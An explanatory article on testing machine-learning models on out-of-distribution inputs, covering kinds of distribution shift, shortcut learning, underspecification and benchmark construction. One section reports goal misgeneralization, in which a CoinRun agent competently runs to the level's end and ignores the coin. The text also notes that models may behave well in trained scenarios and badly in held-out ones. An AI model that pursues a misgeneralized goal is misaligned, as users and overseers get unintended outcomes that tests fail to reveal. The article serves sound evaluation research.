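# Out-of-distribution sampling as a test of robustness: why it helps and what it cannot guarantee

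## What the test is and what it is meant to show

Out-of-distribution (OOD) sampling tests a machine-learning model on inputs that differ from its training data. The tester chooses a source of inputs that differs in some stated respect, draws a sample from it, and counts how often the model still gives the right answer. The source may be photographs that the tester has blurred, scans from a hospital that supplied no training data or, for a language model, situations that its safety training did not cover. Engineers run such tests because models are rarely used under the same conditions they were trained in, and they usually report the results as findings about "robustness".

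A classifier is a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. Suppose developers train one on clear photographs of vehicles. Testers then show it 1,000 new clear photographs, and it names the vehicle correctly in 970. When they add computer-generated fog to the same photographs, it gets 960 right. Accuracy has dropped by one percentage point, well within the limit the testers had set, so they conclude that the classifier is robust.

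The test shows only that, with this fog program at this setting, the classifier lost very little accuracy on these photographs. It still got forty of the foggy photographs wrong. If the photographs are a random sample, a similar figure should hold for the rest of the collection they came from. The test does not establish how accurate the classifier would be in real fog, denser fog or snow, or with a different camera.

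*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a drone detector trained on clear images under ten strengths of synthetic fog. Because the fog was added after the images were taken, the scenes, drone positions and correct answers stayed the same, so any change in the score had to come from visibility. This control requires artificial fog, which follows a fixed rule, thicker towards the middle of the frame and thinner at the edges. The rule ignores distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

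A model's good score on one distortion is a poor guide to its score on others, even similar ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training a model on images with added noise whose frequency statistics matched those of synthetic fog reduced its accuracy on the fog itself. The strength of a distortion is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, mild "glass blur" lowered scores on one question set by 8.1 points, more than most other distortions did at high strength. Results on artificial distortions can still be informative about real ones. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), every training method that helped against synthetic corruptions also helped on real blurry photographs. This is evidence about which methods help with blur, but it doesn't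 establish what accuracy to expect in real fog.

Part of the trouble is the word "robust". ISO/IEC (2025), the joint committee of two international standards bodies, defines robustness in its draft standard 24029-3 as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, says "under a variety of circumstances". The first definition is too strong for any finite test to establish, and the second is so loose that almost any test could be said to meet it. The ISO/IEC draft's pass rule is far narrower than its definition. The tester sets a threshold in advance, and the system counts as robust for the property being tested if the measured drop in performance stays below that threshold.

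In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask that anyone using the word "robustness" first specify what should be robust and what it should be robust to. They criticize the EU's AI Act for requiring high-risk systems to be robust without specifying how to measure robustness. For the vehicle classifier, accuracy at naming vehicles should be robust to one fog program at one setting. These specifications don't settle whether the classifier has to succeed on most foggy photographs or on all of them.

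### The identical-distribution assumption

Ordinary testing assumes that training examples, test examples and the inputs the model receives in use are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution, *P*. Statisticians call such draws IID, for "independent and identically distributed". *P* is the training distribution, which is the one the training examples came from, or that developers assume they came from. It fixes how likely each pairing of an input *x* with a correct label *y* is. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often make the IID assumption, under the name "closed-world assumption".

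If the inputs a model meets in use (the deployment distribution) follow the same distribution *P* as its training data, testing is simple. Accuracy on fresh draws from *P* estimates accuracy on all future draws, and the estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows. Testers usually get fresh draws by holding back a random part of the dataset, so the test examples come from the same pool as the training examples, as Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. This is called an in-distribution test. It measures performance on *P*, and the result applies to the deployment distribution only to the extent that the two match. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) explains this formally. When the training and test distributions are identical, a model of limited complexity that does well on its training data will, with high probability,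 also do well on test data. This guarantee no longer holds when the input distributions differ.

"Out of distribution" (OOD) describes how a source of inputs relates to a particular model's training data. The drone researchers trained a second detector on a mixture of clear and foggy images. For that detector, the same foggy test images are not OOD in the same sense, because it learned from the same kind of fog. Inputs can also be OOD as a group even when each one looks ordinary. ISO/IEC give the example of a system meant for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used where 80% of the speakers are men. Each voice is of a familiar kind, but the different mixture can change overall performance.

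A tester might define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by the system's intended domain of use or by its training data. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's intended domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may have seen too few examples of the rare sign to learn it. The ISO/IEC draft mostly defines OOD by the intended domain. Machine-learning researchers more often define it by the training data, as in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), where test data are OOD whenever the training and test distributions differ. Under this second definition, the rare sign, which a car will meet on the road, deserves its own test.

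### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one on which someone tests or uses the model. The usual classification comes from splitting the joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

**Covariate shift** changes which inputs appear, *P*(*x*), but not the right answer for a given input, *P*(*y*|*x*). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons, in which a drawn cat should still be labelled a cat. The online chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a more serious case, a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients but few from healthy men of that age, so it collected blood from university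 students instead. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease.

Adding fog to a photograph of a vehicle is also covariate shift, as long as the vehicle is still recognizable. If the fog is too thick for anyone to identify the vehicle, the image no longer supports the label carried over from the clear photograph, and a wrong answer reflects a flaw in the test.

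**Label shift** changes how common each answer is, *P*(*y*), while the inputs that go with each answer, *P*(*x*|*y*), stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, followed by use on the general population. If a classifier raises the alarm for 95% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones, about 90% of its alarms in the study are correct. Where one person in a hundred is infected, fewer than 9% are correct, although neither the classifier nor the disease has changed.

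**Concept shift** changes the right answer, *P*(*y*|*x*), for inputs that look the same as before. Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone. For this reason, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learning method and holds that robustness to arbitrary concept shift is impossible. A tester can't produce concept shift by adding fog or noise, and needs fresh labels from the new place or time.

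### An average and a minimum

Three quantities are easy to run together under the word "robust". Write *f* for the classifier. The first is its expected accuracy on the training distribution, which an in-distribution test estimates:

$$A = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

This is the chance that *f* gives the right label for an example drawn at random from *P*.

Average-case robustness is the expected success rate over a stated distribution of shifted inputs. For alterations such as fog, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as

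$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(c(x))=y\,]\big]$$

Here *c* is one alteration, such as fog of a certain density, and *C* determines how often each alteration occurs. *R*<sub>avg</sub> is the probability that the classifier still labels a randomly drawn image correctly after an alteration drawn from *C* is applied to it. The ImageNet-C benchmark of corrupted photographs was built to approximate this number.

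Worst-case robustness is success on every input in a stated set *S*:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{(x,y)\in S}\,\mathbf{1}[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. *R*<sub>worst</sub> is the minimum of this term over *S*, so it is 1 only if the classifier is right on every member of *S*. A single mistake makes it 0, however rarely that member turns up. *R*<sub>avg</sub> is an average, so it can stay close to 1 if mistakes are rare.

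Average-case and worst-case robustness can be far apart. Suppose the vehicle classifier is right on 97% of photographs in light fog and 60% in dense fog. If 2% of foggy photographs have dense fog, its average-case robustness is 96.3%. If the camera is moved to a valley where half of them do, the figure falls to 78.5%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. *R*<sub>worst</sub> over all these photographs is 0 in both places.

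An average means little without its weights, which can even determine which model looks best. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) ranked eleven driving models in clear conditions and again under each of several distortions. Fog reversed the order of 10 of the 55 pairs and snow reversed 17, with OneVL rising from seventh place to second under snow. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that rankings can also change with the strength of a single distortion, in this case image contrast, which one overall average hides. Lohn covered about the same fraction of each image with either one large patch or many small ones, and all five networks did worse with the small ones, so a score for "robustness to occlusion" would depend on the mix of patch sizes.

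People use "worst case" for both the lowest accuracy under any one condition and the result on the worst single input, but only the second concerns every input. The adversarial measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich present alongside their average is of the first kind, since it takes the lowest *accuracy* over a set of small changes to the image. That minimum could be 90% even though the most damaging change caused one image in ten to be mislabelled. In the fog example, accuracy at the worst density is 60%, while the worst photograph scores 0.

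A random sample estimates *R*<sub>avg</sub>. One failure in the sample refutes *R*<sub>worst</sub> = 1, but a sample without failures does not rule out failures on the members of *S* that weren't drawn. These include adversarial examples, which people find by searching for inputs that make the model fail. The introduction to a companion standard from ISO/IEC (2023) similarly distinguishes demonstrating statistically that a system maintains its performance from proving it.

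### Answering an unfamiliar input, and noticing one

OOD detection is a different task from testing a model on OOD inputs. The test measures whether the model gives the right answer to those inputs, while a detector flags an input as unfamiliar so that the system can slow down, refuse or call a person. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, a classifier may correctly identify a lorry in fog without the fog being flagged as unfamiliar, or a detector may flag the fog while the classifier misidentifies the lorry.

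Some inputs have no correct label among those a classifier can give, so the only useful response is to flag them as out-of-distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier applied to an image of an aeroplane. The classifier may still give a confident answer if the aeroplane shares the features it uses to tell cats from dogs. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether dogs could be detected by how far their internal representations lay from those of the training images. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and the detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

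For some inputs, a warning that the input is unfamiliar is little use. Lohn argues that detecting an unfamiliar input reveals little about how the model will behave on it, and a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to swerve or keep its course.

Researchers disagree about which shifted inputs a model should handle and which it should detect. Some hold that a model should cope with every covariate shift, which would leave only new categories for detection. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues against this because some covariate shifts degrade the input so badly that the task no longer has a well-defined answer. The second view seems right for very dense fog, and it means the tester must decide beforehand which inputs the system should answer and which it should decline. Otherwise, the person reporting the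 results can count a refusal in dense fog as a success or a failure, depending on which they prefer.

### The order of work

A test on OOD inputs goes through five steps, and a mistake in an early one undoes the later ones.

1. **Build the inputs.** Name the shift and produce it, either by altering existing inputs with a known procedure (a synthetic shift) or by collecting unmodified data from another place or time (a natural shift). Write down the intended domain of use, the expected behaviour and the pass threshold now, before any results exist.
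2. **Check that they are new.** If the developers trained the classifier on output from the same fog program, the test has become largely an in-distribution one.
3. **Score them.** Use the same measure on the clear and the foggy photographs, and report both scores as well as the drop. A classifier that falls from 60% to 59% has a small drop and is still wrong two times in five.
4. **Infer.** Work out which larger population of inputs the sample represents, and how precisely it measures performance there.
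5. **State the claim.** For the vehicle classifier it would run: on photographs from this collection, with fog from this program at this density, it names the vehicle correctly about 96% of the time.

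## What a test on familiar data misses

Training gives a model a rule for turning inputs into answers, but many other rules would usually fit the training examples just as well. An in-distribution test catches rules that only memorize those examples, because such rules fail on new ones. It cannot distinguish two rules that agree on nearly all familiar inputs, even if they give opposite answers elsewhere.

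### The animal and the background

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and half its photographs show each animal. In 98% of the photographs, cows are on grass and camels are on sand. In the other 2%, the backgrounds are swapped. One model uses only the background and classifies any photograph with grass as a cow. Another uses the animal itself and is right 97% of the time, whatever the background.

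| Test set | Backgrounds that match | Background reader | Animal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| Reversed | 2% | 2% | 97% |

The wrong model scores one point higher on the familiar photographs. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would only make the tester more certain of that lead.

In 1,000 familiar photographs, the two models give different answers on about 49. In 29 of these the background matches and the animal reader has made a mistake. In 19 the background is misleading and the animal reader is right. (These are rounded.) On all the other photographs the models are right together or wrong together, which adds the same amount to both scores. For any two models *f* and *g* and any test distribution *Q*,

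$$\text{Acc}_Q(f)-\text{Acc}_Q(g)=\Pr_Q[f\text{ right},\,g\text{ wrong}]-\Pr_Q[f\text{ wrong},\,g\text{ right}]$$

An input helps us choose between two rules only if the rules give different outputs for it. The two models disagree on 500 of 1,000 balanced photographs, and 485 of those 500 favour the animal reader.

A tester who suspected that a model was relying on the background could learn the same thing from familiar data by scoring the 20 misleading photographs separately. The model that relies on the animal would get about 19 right, and the one that relies on the background would get none. But somebody has to think of sorting by background first, and if every cow in the collection stood on grass, there would be nothing to pull out.

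Lohn argues that image classifiers lose accuracy gradually, rather than abruptly at a boundary, as inputs move away from the training data. But a gradual decline is not evidence of a sound rule. The background reader's accuracy would also fall gradually, because it equals the share of images with matching backgrounds. It would still score 90% on a test set where 90% of the backgrounds match.

### Shortcut learning

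Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "shortcut" for a rule, like the background reader's, that does well on in-distribution tests but fails on OOD ones. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so at least three rules fitted the data, based on shape, number of white pixels and location. The network learned location, and when the stars and moons changed corners, it did no better than guessing.

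People wanted the network to use shape, but the training pictures were equally consistent with a rule based on location. In such a case, the network's design can determine which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

A bigger dataset often doesn't remove shortcuts. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so more photos of cows will still mostly show grass. Geirhos and colleagues found shortcut opportunities even in very large datasets. They recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, a rule adapted from animal psychology. One way to apply the rule is to test a baseline that cannot have the ability, such as a program that answers questions about a film without seeing it. If the baseline scores well, a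 model could also score well by using a shortcut.

### Pneumonia across hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) show in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* how much a shortcut can raise a model's score on familiar data. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

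Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A baseline that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, scored 0.861. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from both. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions of an image were also enough to identify NIH X-rays.

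Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help the pneumonia network rank patients within that hospital. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. Its 0.815 in Indiana was about as good as its score within either training hospital, so it was not much worse at reading X-rays there. The 0.931 was too high because it included easy comparisons between Mount Sinai and NIH patients.

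To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. The network trained with 5% pneumonia at each hospital scored 0.739 on familiar data and 0.732 in Indiana. The network trained with 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH scored 0.899 and 0.641. A tester who saw only the familiar scores would have chosen the second network. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap of about 0.26 between the second network's two scores is far too large to be due to chance.

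A classifier's score on held-back data can overestimate its performance even on other patients at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. It scored an AUC of 0.76 on held-back patients from the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period of the pandemic. These scores alone don't show whether the classifier relied on a shortcut.

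### Underspecification

In the cow and pneumonia examples, the shortcut raised the score on familiar data, so training favoured it. Sometimes relying on a shortcut makes no difference to that score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on in-distribution data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes things like the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

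They give a simple example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not *β* or *D* separately. For example, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at 30% with the first pair and below 5% with the second.

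For neural networks, the researchers retrained the same model many times, usually changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test, then ran "stress tests", which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. If the training data had made the model learn a bad rule, every copy should have the same defect, so differences between copies show that the data allowed more than one rule.

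| Retrained models | Ordinary score | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 language models (BERT) judging sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human ratings | Correlation with job statistics by gender: 0.3 to 0.7 |
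| 100 language models (BERT) resolving pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with job statistics by gender: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The last two stress tests measured how strongly a model's links between gender and profession correlated with the actual share of women in each job. A model that did not use gender would show no correlation. Some copies relied on gender far more than others, and their ordinary scores barely predicted which ones would.

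The medical results show the same pattern, but less strongly. The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from training. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the ordinary test. Two copies whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well on the familiar cameras differed in this respect on the new one. Accuracy on one skin type also varied among ten copies of a skin-condition classifier by more than chance would easily explain, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

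The spread also depends on the stress test. Among the 50 image classifiers, it was more than twenty times the spread on the ordinary test for pixelated images, but only about twice for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Ordinary accuracy often predicts accuracy under shift when models differ widely in quality, but it predicted little among these 50, which were nearly equal.

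McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had found an even wider spread. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar data, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped.

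Most of the spread disappeared on pairs in the same test set for which the shortcut gives the right answer. When the first sentence just had an extra phrase such as "by the actor", every copy scored between 98% and 100%. These pairs were also new to the models, but scores on them couldn't show whether a copy used grammar or matched words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the two groups of copies occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights. This suggests that the groups had learned different rules, and that the spread wasn't just noise around a single rule.

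A stress-test result applies only to the trained model tested. D'Amour and colleagues warn against treating it as a fact about the architecture or the training method. If the developers retrain with a new seed, the old result may no longer hold.

Researchers also use "underspecification" for incomplete instructions, which is a separate problem. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on task descriptions that lacked details. On many tasks, the models interpreted the description the same way across 25 attempts, so comparing the attempts would not reveal that other readings existed.

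### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game used to train reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "go right" earned the same reward as "get the coin". When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

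Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent remains competent in a new setting but behaves as though it had a different goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Both lower the score, so a tester who records only the score can't tell them apart. The researchers consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes.

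An agent with the wrong goal can still score well above zero and appear partly successful. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often on the way across, and the paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding lava and monsters.

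Moving the coin ruled out one explanation, but the agent might still have learned either to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Both rules predict the same behaviour wherever the coin is, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "go right".

The same principle helps in training. The training levels already had highly varied, computer-generated layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

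### Current language models and reasoners

Most of these experiments are old and used networks much weaker than current ones, and several used toy tasks. Whether the failure persists in current networks matters for alignment training, among other things, because a model can behave well in the scenarios it was trained on and badly in held-out ones.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that had learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning, mainly two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions, as usual, and another on its test questions. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% on the test questions before this training and 74.0% after it, whichever set of questions it was trained on. With supervised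 fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate supplied solutions, it scored 42.0% after training on the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a good score on unseen questions is now weak evidence of how well these models generalize. The equal scores alone don't establish that, because a model that had properly learned the mathematics would also score equally well whether or not it had seen the test questions. The case for a hidden weakness depends on the stress tests that followed.

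In one of these, they trained two models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five groups of 80, each further in meaning from the training set than the last. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over the untrained version shrank from 7.25 points in the nearest group to 1.25 in the fourth, and in the fifth it became a loss of 2.5 points. The smaller model showed the same trend. The trend is more convincing than the loss in the fifth group, since 2.5 points in a group of 80 is two problems.

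Another test changed the rules of mathematics. A problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. On the ordinary version, a model that applies the stated rule and one that repeats the rule it learned both answer 14, so ordinary problems can't distinguish them. On problems with changed rules, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty questions explain little of the drop. In one published example, the model ignored the new order of operations and used the normal one.

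This is good evidence that the models often fall back on familiar rules. But the comparison is between the same trained models' results on two sets of problems, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning caused the habit. Some of the lost points may also reflect the extra difficulty of working with an unfamiliar rule.

Averages can also hide such differences. When Chen and colleagues trained five models on different difficulty levels of MATH, the models' average scores across all levels were nearly identical. But on the hardest problems, the model trained at that level scored much higher than the others.

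Slightly newer models are also sensitive to changes in how a problem is presented. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scores on inputs in their normal order and on shuffled ones. With full shuffling, Qwen3-14B fell from 98.0% to 65.0% on one set of tasks, labelled MATH, but only from 98.0% to 95.0% on another, labelled CONTEXT. On a third, with analogies, it fell from 68.5% to 15.5%. Drops like these could occur because the model relies on the usual order, or because it understands each part but has trouble putting the parts back together. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is happening.

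The recent results show that models with high scores on familiar problems can still score much lower under particular shifts. These results concern small open models, though. Chen and colleagues did not test the leading commercial systems, which may do much better on the same changes.

### Choosing a shift that separates the rules

A stress test exposes a bad rule only if the tester picks a shift on which that rule and the good one give different answers. In the star-and-moon example, randomizing the size of the objects would expose a network that counted white pixels. The actual network, which relied on location, would have passed, so a tester who ran only that test would have missed that it could not recognize a star in the wrong corner.

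Even a test on data from a new hospital may not show which rule a network has learned. Zech and colleagues discuss networks that look for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of the condition also show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, and a network could learn to detect the tube instead. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the network might score well at many new sites. But it would miss patients who arrive in the emergency department with no tube yet, and they need it most. To expose this rule, a tester needs X-rays of untreated patients, which could come from the original hospital.

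The tester may not know that another rule also fits the data. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. The two groups had different rates of pneumonia, so a network could use the department to help predict the disease. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one machine's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

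A few standard stress tests can still miss weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues found that a copy's rank on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its rank on another, unless both tested the same weakness. They also mathematically analysed a simple network whose first layer has fixed random weights. For any one such network, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error. The same shift barely affected a second network with different random weights, although both had the same error on familiar data. The damaging shift depended on random choices made during training, so a list of shifts drawn up beforehand may not include it.

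## Building the shifted inputs

A tester can get shifted inputs by altering inputs that already have labels, collecting new ones, setting aside part of the training data, or searching for inputs that a model gets wrong. The choice affects what a low score means. A tester who adds artificial fog to photographs knows exactly what changed, but real fog may have a different effect. Photographs from a new place provide a real shift, but they differ from the training data in many ways, any of which could have caused the errors.

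### Corrupting labelled images

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-C is a set of corrupted copies of its validation images, which researchers use for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption in four families:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
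| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

They then built the test set in four steps.

1. They wrote a program for each type, with five levels of severity. This gives 75 corruptions.
2. Where they could, they added random variation within a level, so that each photograph gets its own pattern of fog.
3. They applied the corruptions to the validation images and kept the original labels.
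4. They published the results as fixed files, so that everyone tests on the same images.

This approach takes little work because nobody has to relabel the inputs. The fixed list of corruptions also makes it harder for researchers to report only those on which their own method does well.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tell researchers not to train networks on the 15 corruptions, and ask anyone who does to state it clearly. Training on them would make a network look more robust than it is, because in earlier work they cite, networks trained on one type of blur did not generalize to other types. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Developers can follow this rule only if they know what is in their training data. Huge training sets collected from the web probably contain many common corruptions, which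 is why a later benchmark, LAION-C, uses stranger ones.

The benchmark measures average rather than worst-case performance because it is meant to test how classifiers handle the poor images found in ordinary use, and nobody chooses snow or camera shake to fool a classifier. The paper compares this with speech recognition, where researchers concentrate on street noise and background chatter because these are always present. The overall score weights all 15 corruption types equally, so an operator whose images are often affected by fog but never by frosted glass should recompute it with different weights.

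A synthetic corruption may imitate the real condition poorly, like the fog that ignores distance, and improvements on synthetic corruptions often carry over only weakly to natural shifts. The procedure can also introduce a second change. ImageNet-C's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A tester building a similar set can control for this by saving the clean images the same way. A severe corruption can also hide the object altogether. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

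### Collecting new photographs

New photographs avoid the problem of imitation, but how people select them can change the result a great deal. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to produce an in-distribution test by making a new ImageNet test set as much like the original as possible.

ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the source of the original ImageNet images, uploaded over a similar period. To choose them, the researchers showed paid online workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could estimate how often workers selected those. For each category, they drew ten new images whose selection rates matched the originals, and they removed wrongly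 labelled ones by hand.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain this, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. The researchers then built two more sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only the rule for choosing images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
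|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed the labels in all three sets, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. That difference is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks they tested, excluding the oldest designs. An accuracy figure for "new photographs from the same source" therefore means little unless the tester reports how people chose the photographs.

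Even the matching rule may have made the set harder than intended. With about ten workers per image, the selection rate is noisy, so some hard images get a high rate by luck and the matching step treats them as easy. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of statistical bias in this kind of replication by Engstrom and colleagues, who estimate that the drop is less than 3.6%.

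Recht and colleagues could not determine what made the new images harder, but they suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possibilities. Tests based on natural shifts usually have this weakness, because they measure a drop in accuracy without identifying its cause.

Collectors can regain some control by deciding in advance how people should take the photographs. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the makers of ObjectNet crowd-sourced its images while controlling the background, the rotation of the object and the viewpoint. This breaks the usual links between an object and its surroundings, so a model that relies on the background should do badly. The photographs are real, but they show unusual views, such as an upside-down chair, more often than people see them in everyday life.

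Another approach is to collect data that differ from the training data in a way a deployed system will have to handle, such as coming from a new place or a later time. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled a set of such tests in *WILDS*. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and is tested on images from a different hospital. In another, it classifies land or building use in satellite images taken in later years than its training images. In a third, it identifies animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at new locations.

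These tests come close to measuring what an operator wants to know, such as whether the model will work at the next hospital, but they don't isolate the cause of a drop in performance. A new hospital may have different scanners, tissue-staining methods and patients. If the proportion of diseased samples also changes, there is label shift too. As in the pneumonia study, explaining a drop takes further experiments.

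### Holding out a whole source

A developer who has data from several sources can make an OOD test without collecting more data. The developer leaves one source out of training, tests the model on it, and repeats this for each source.

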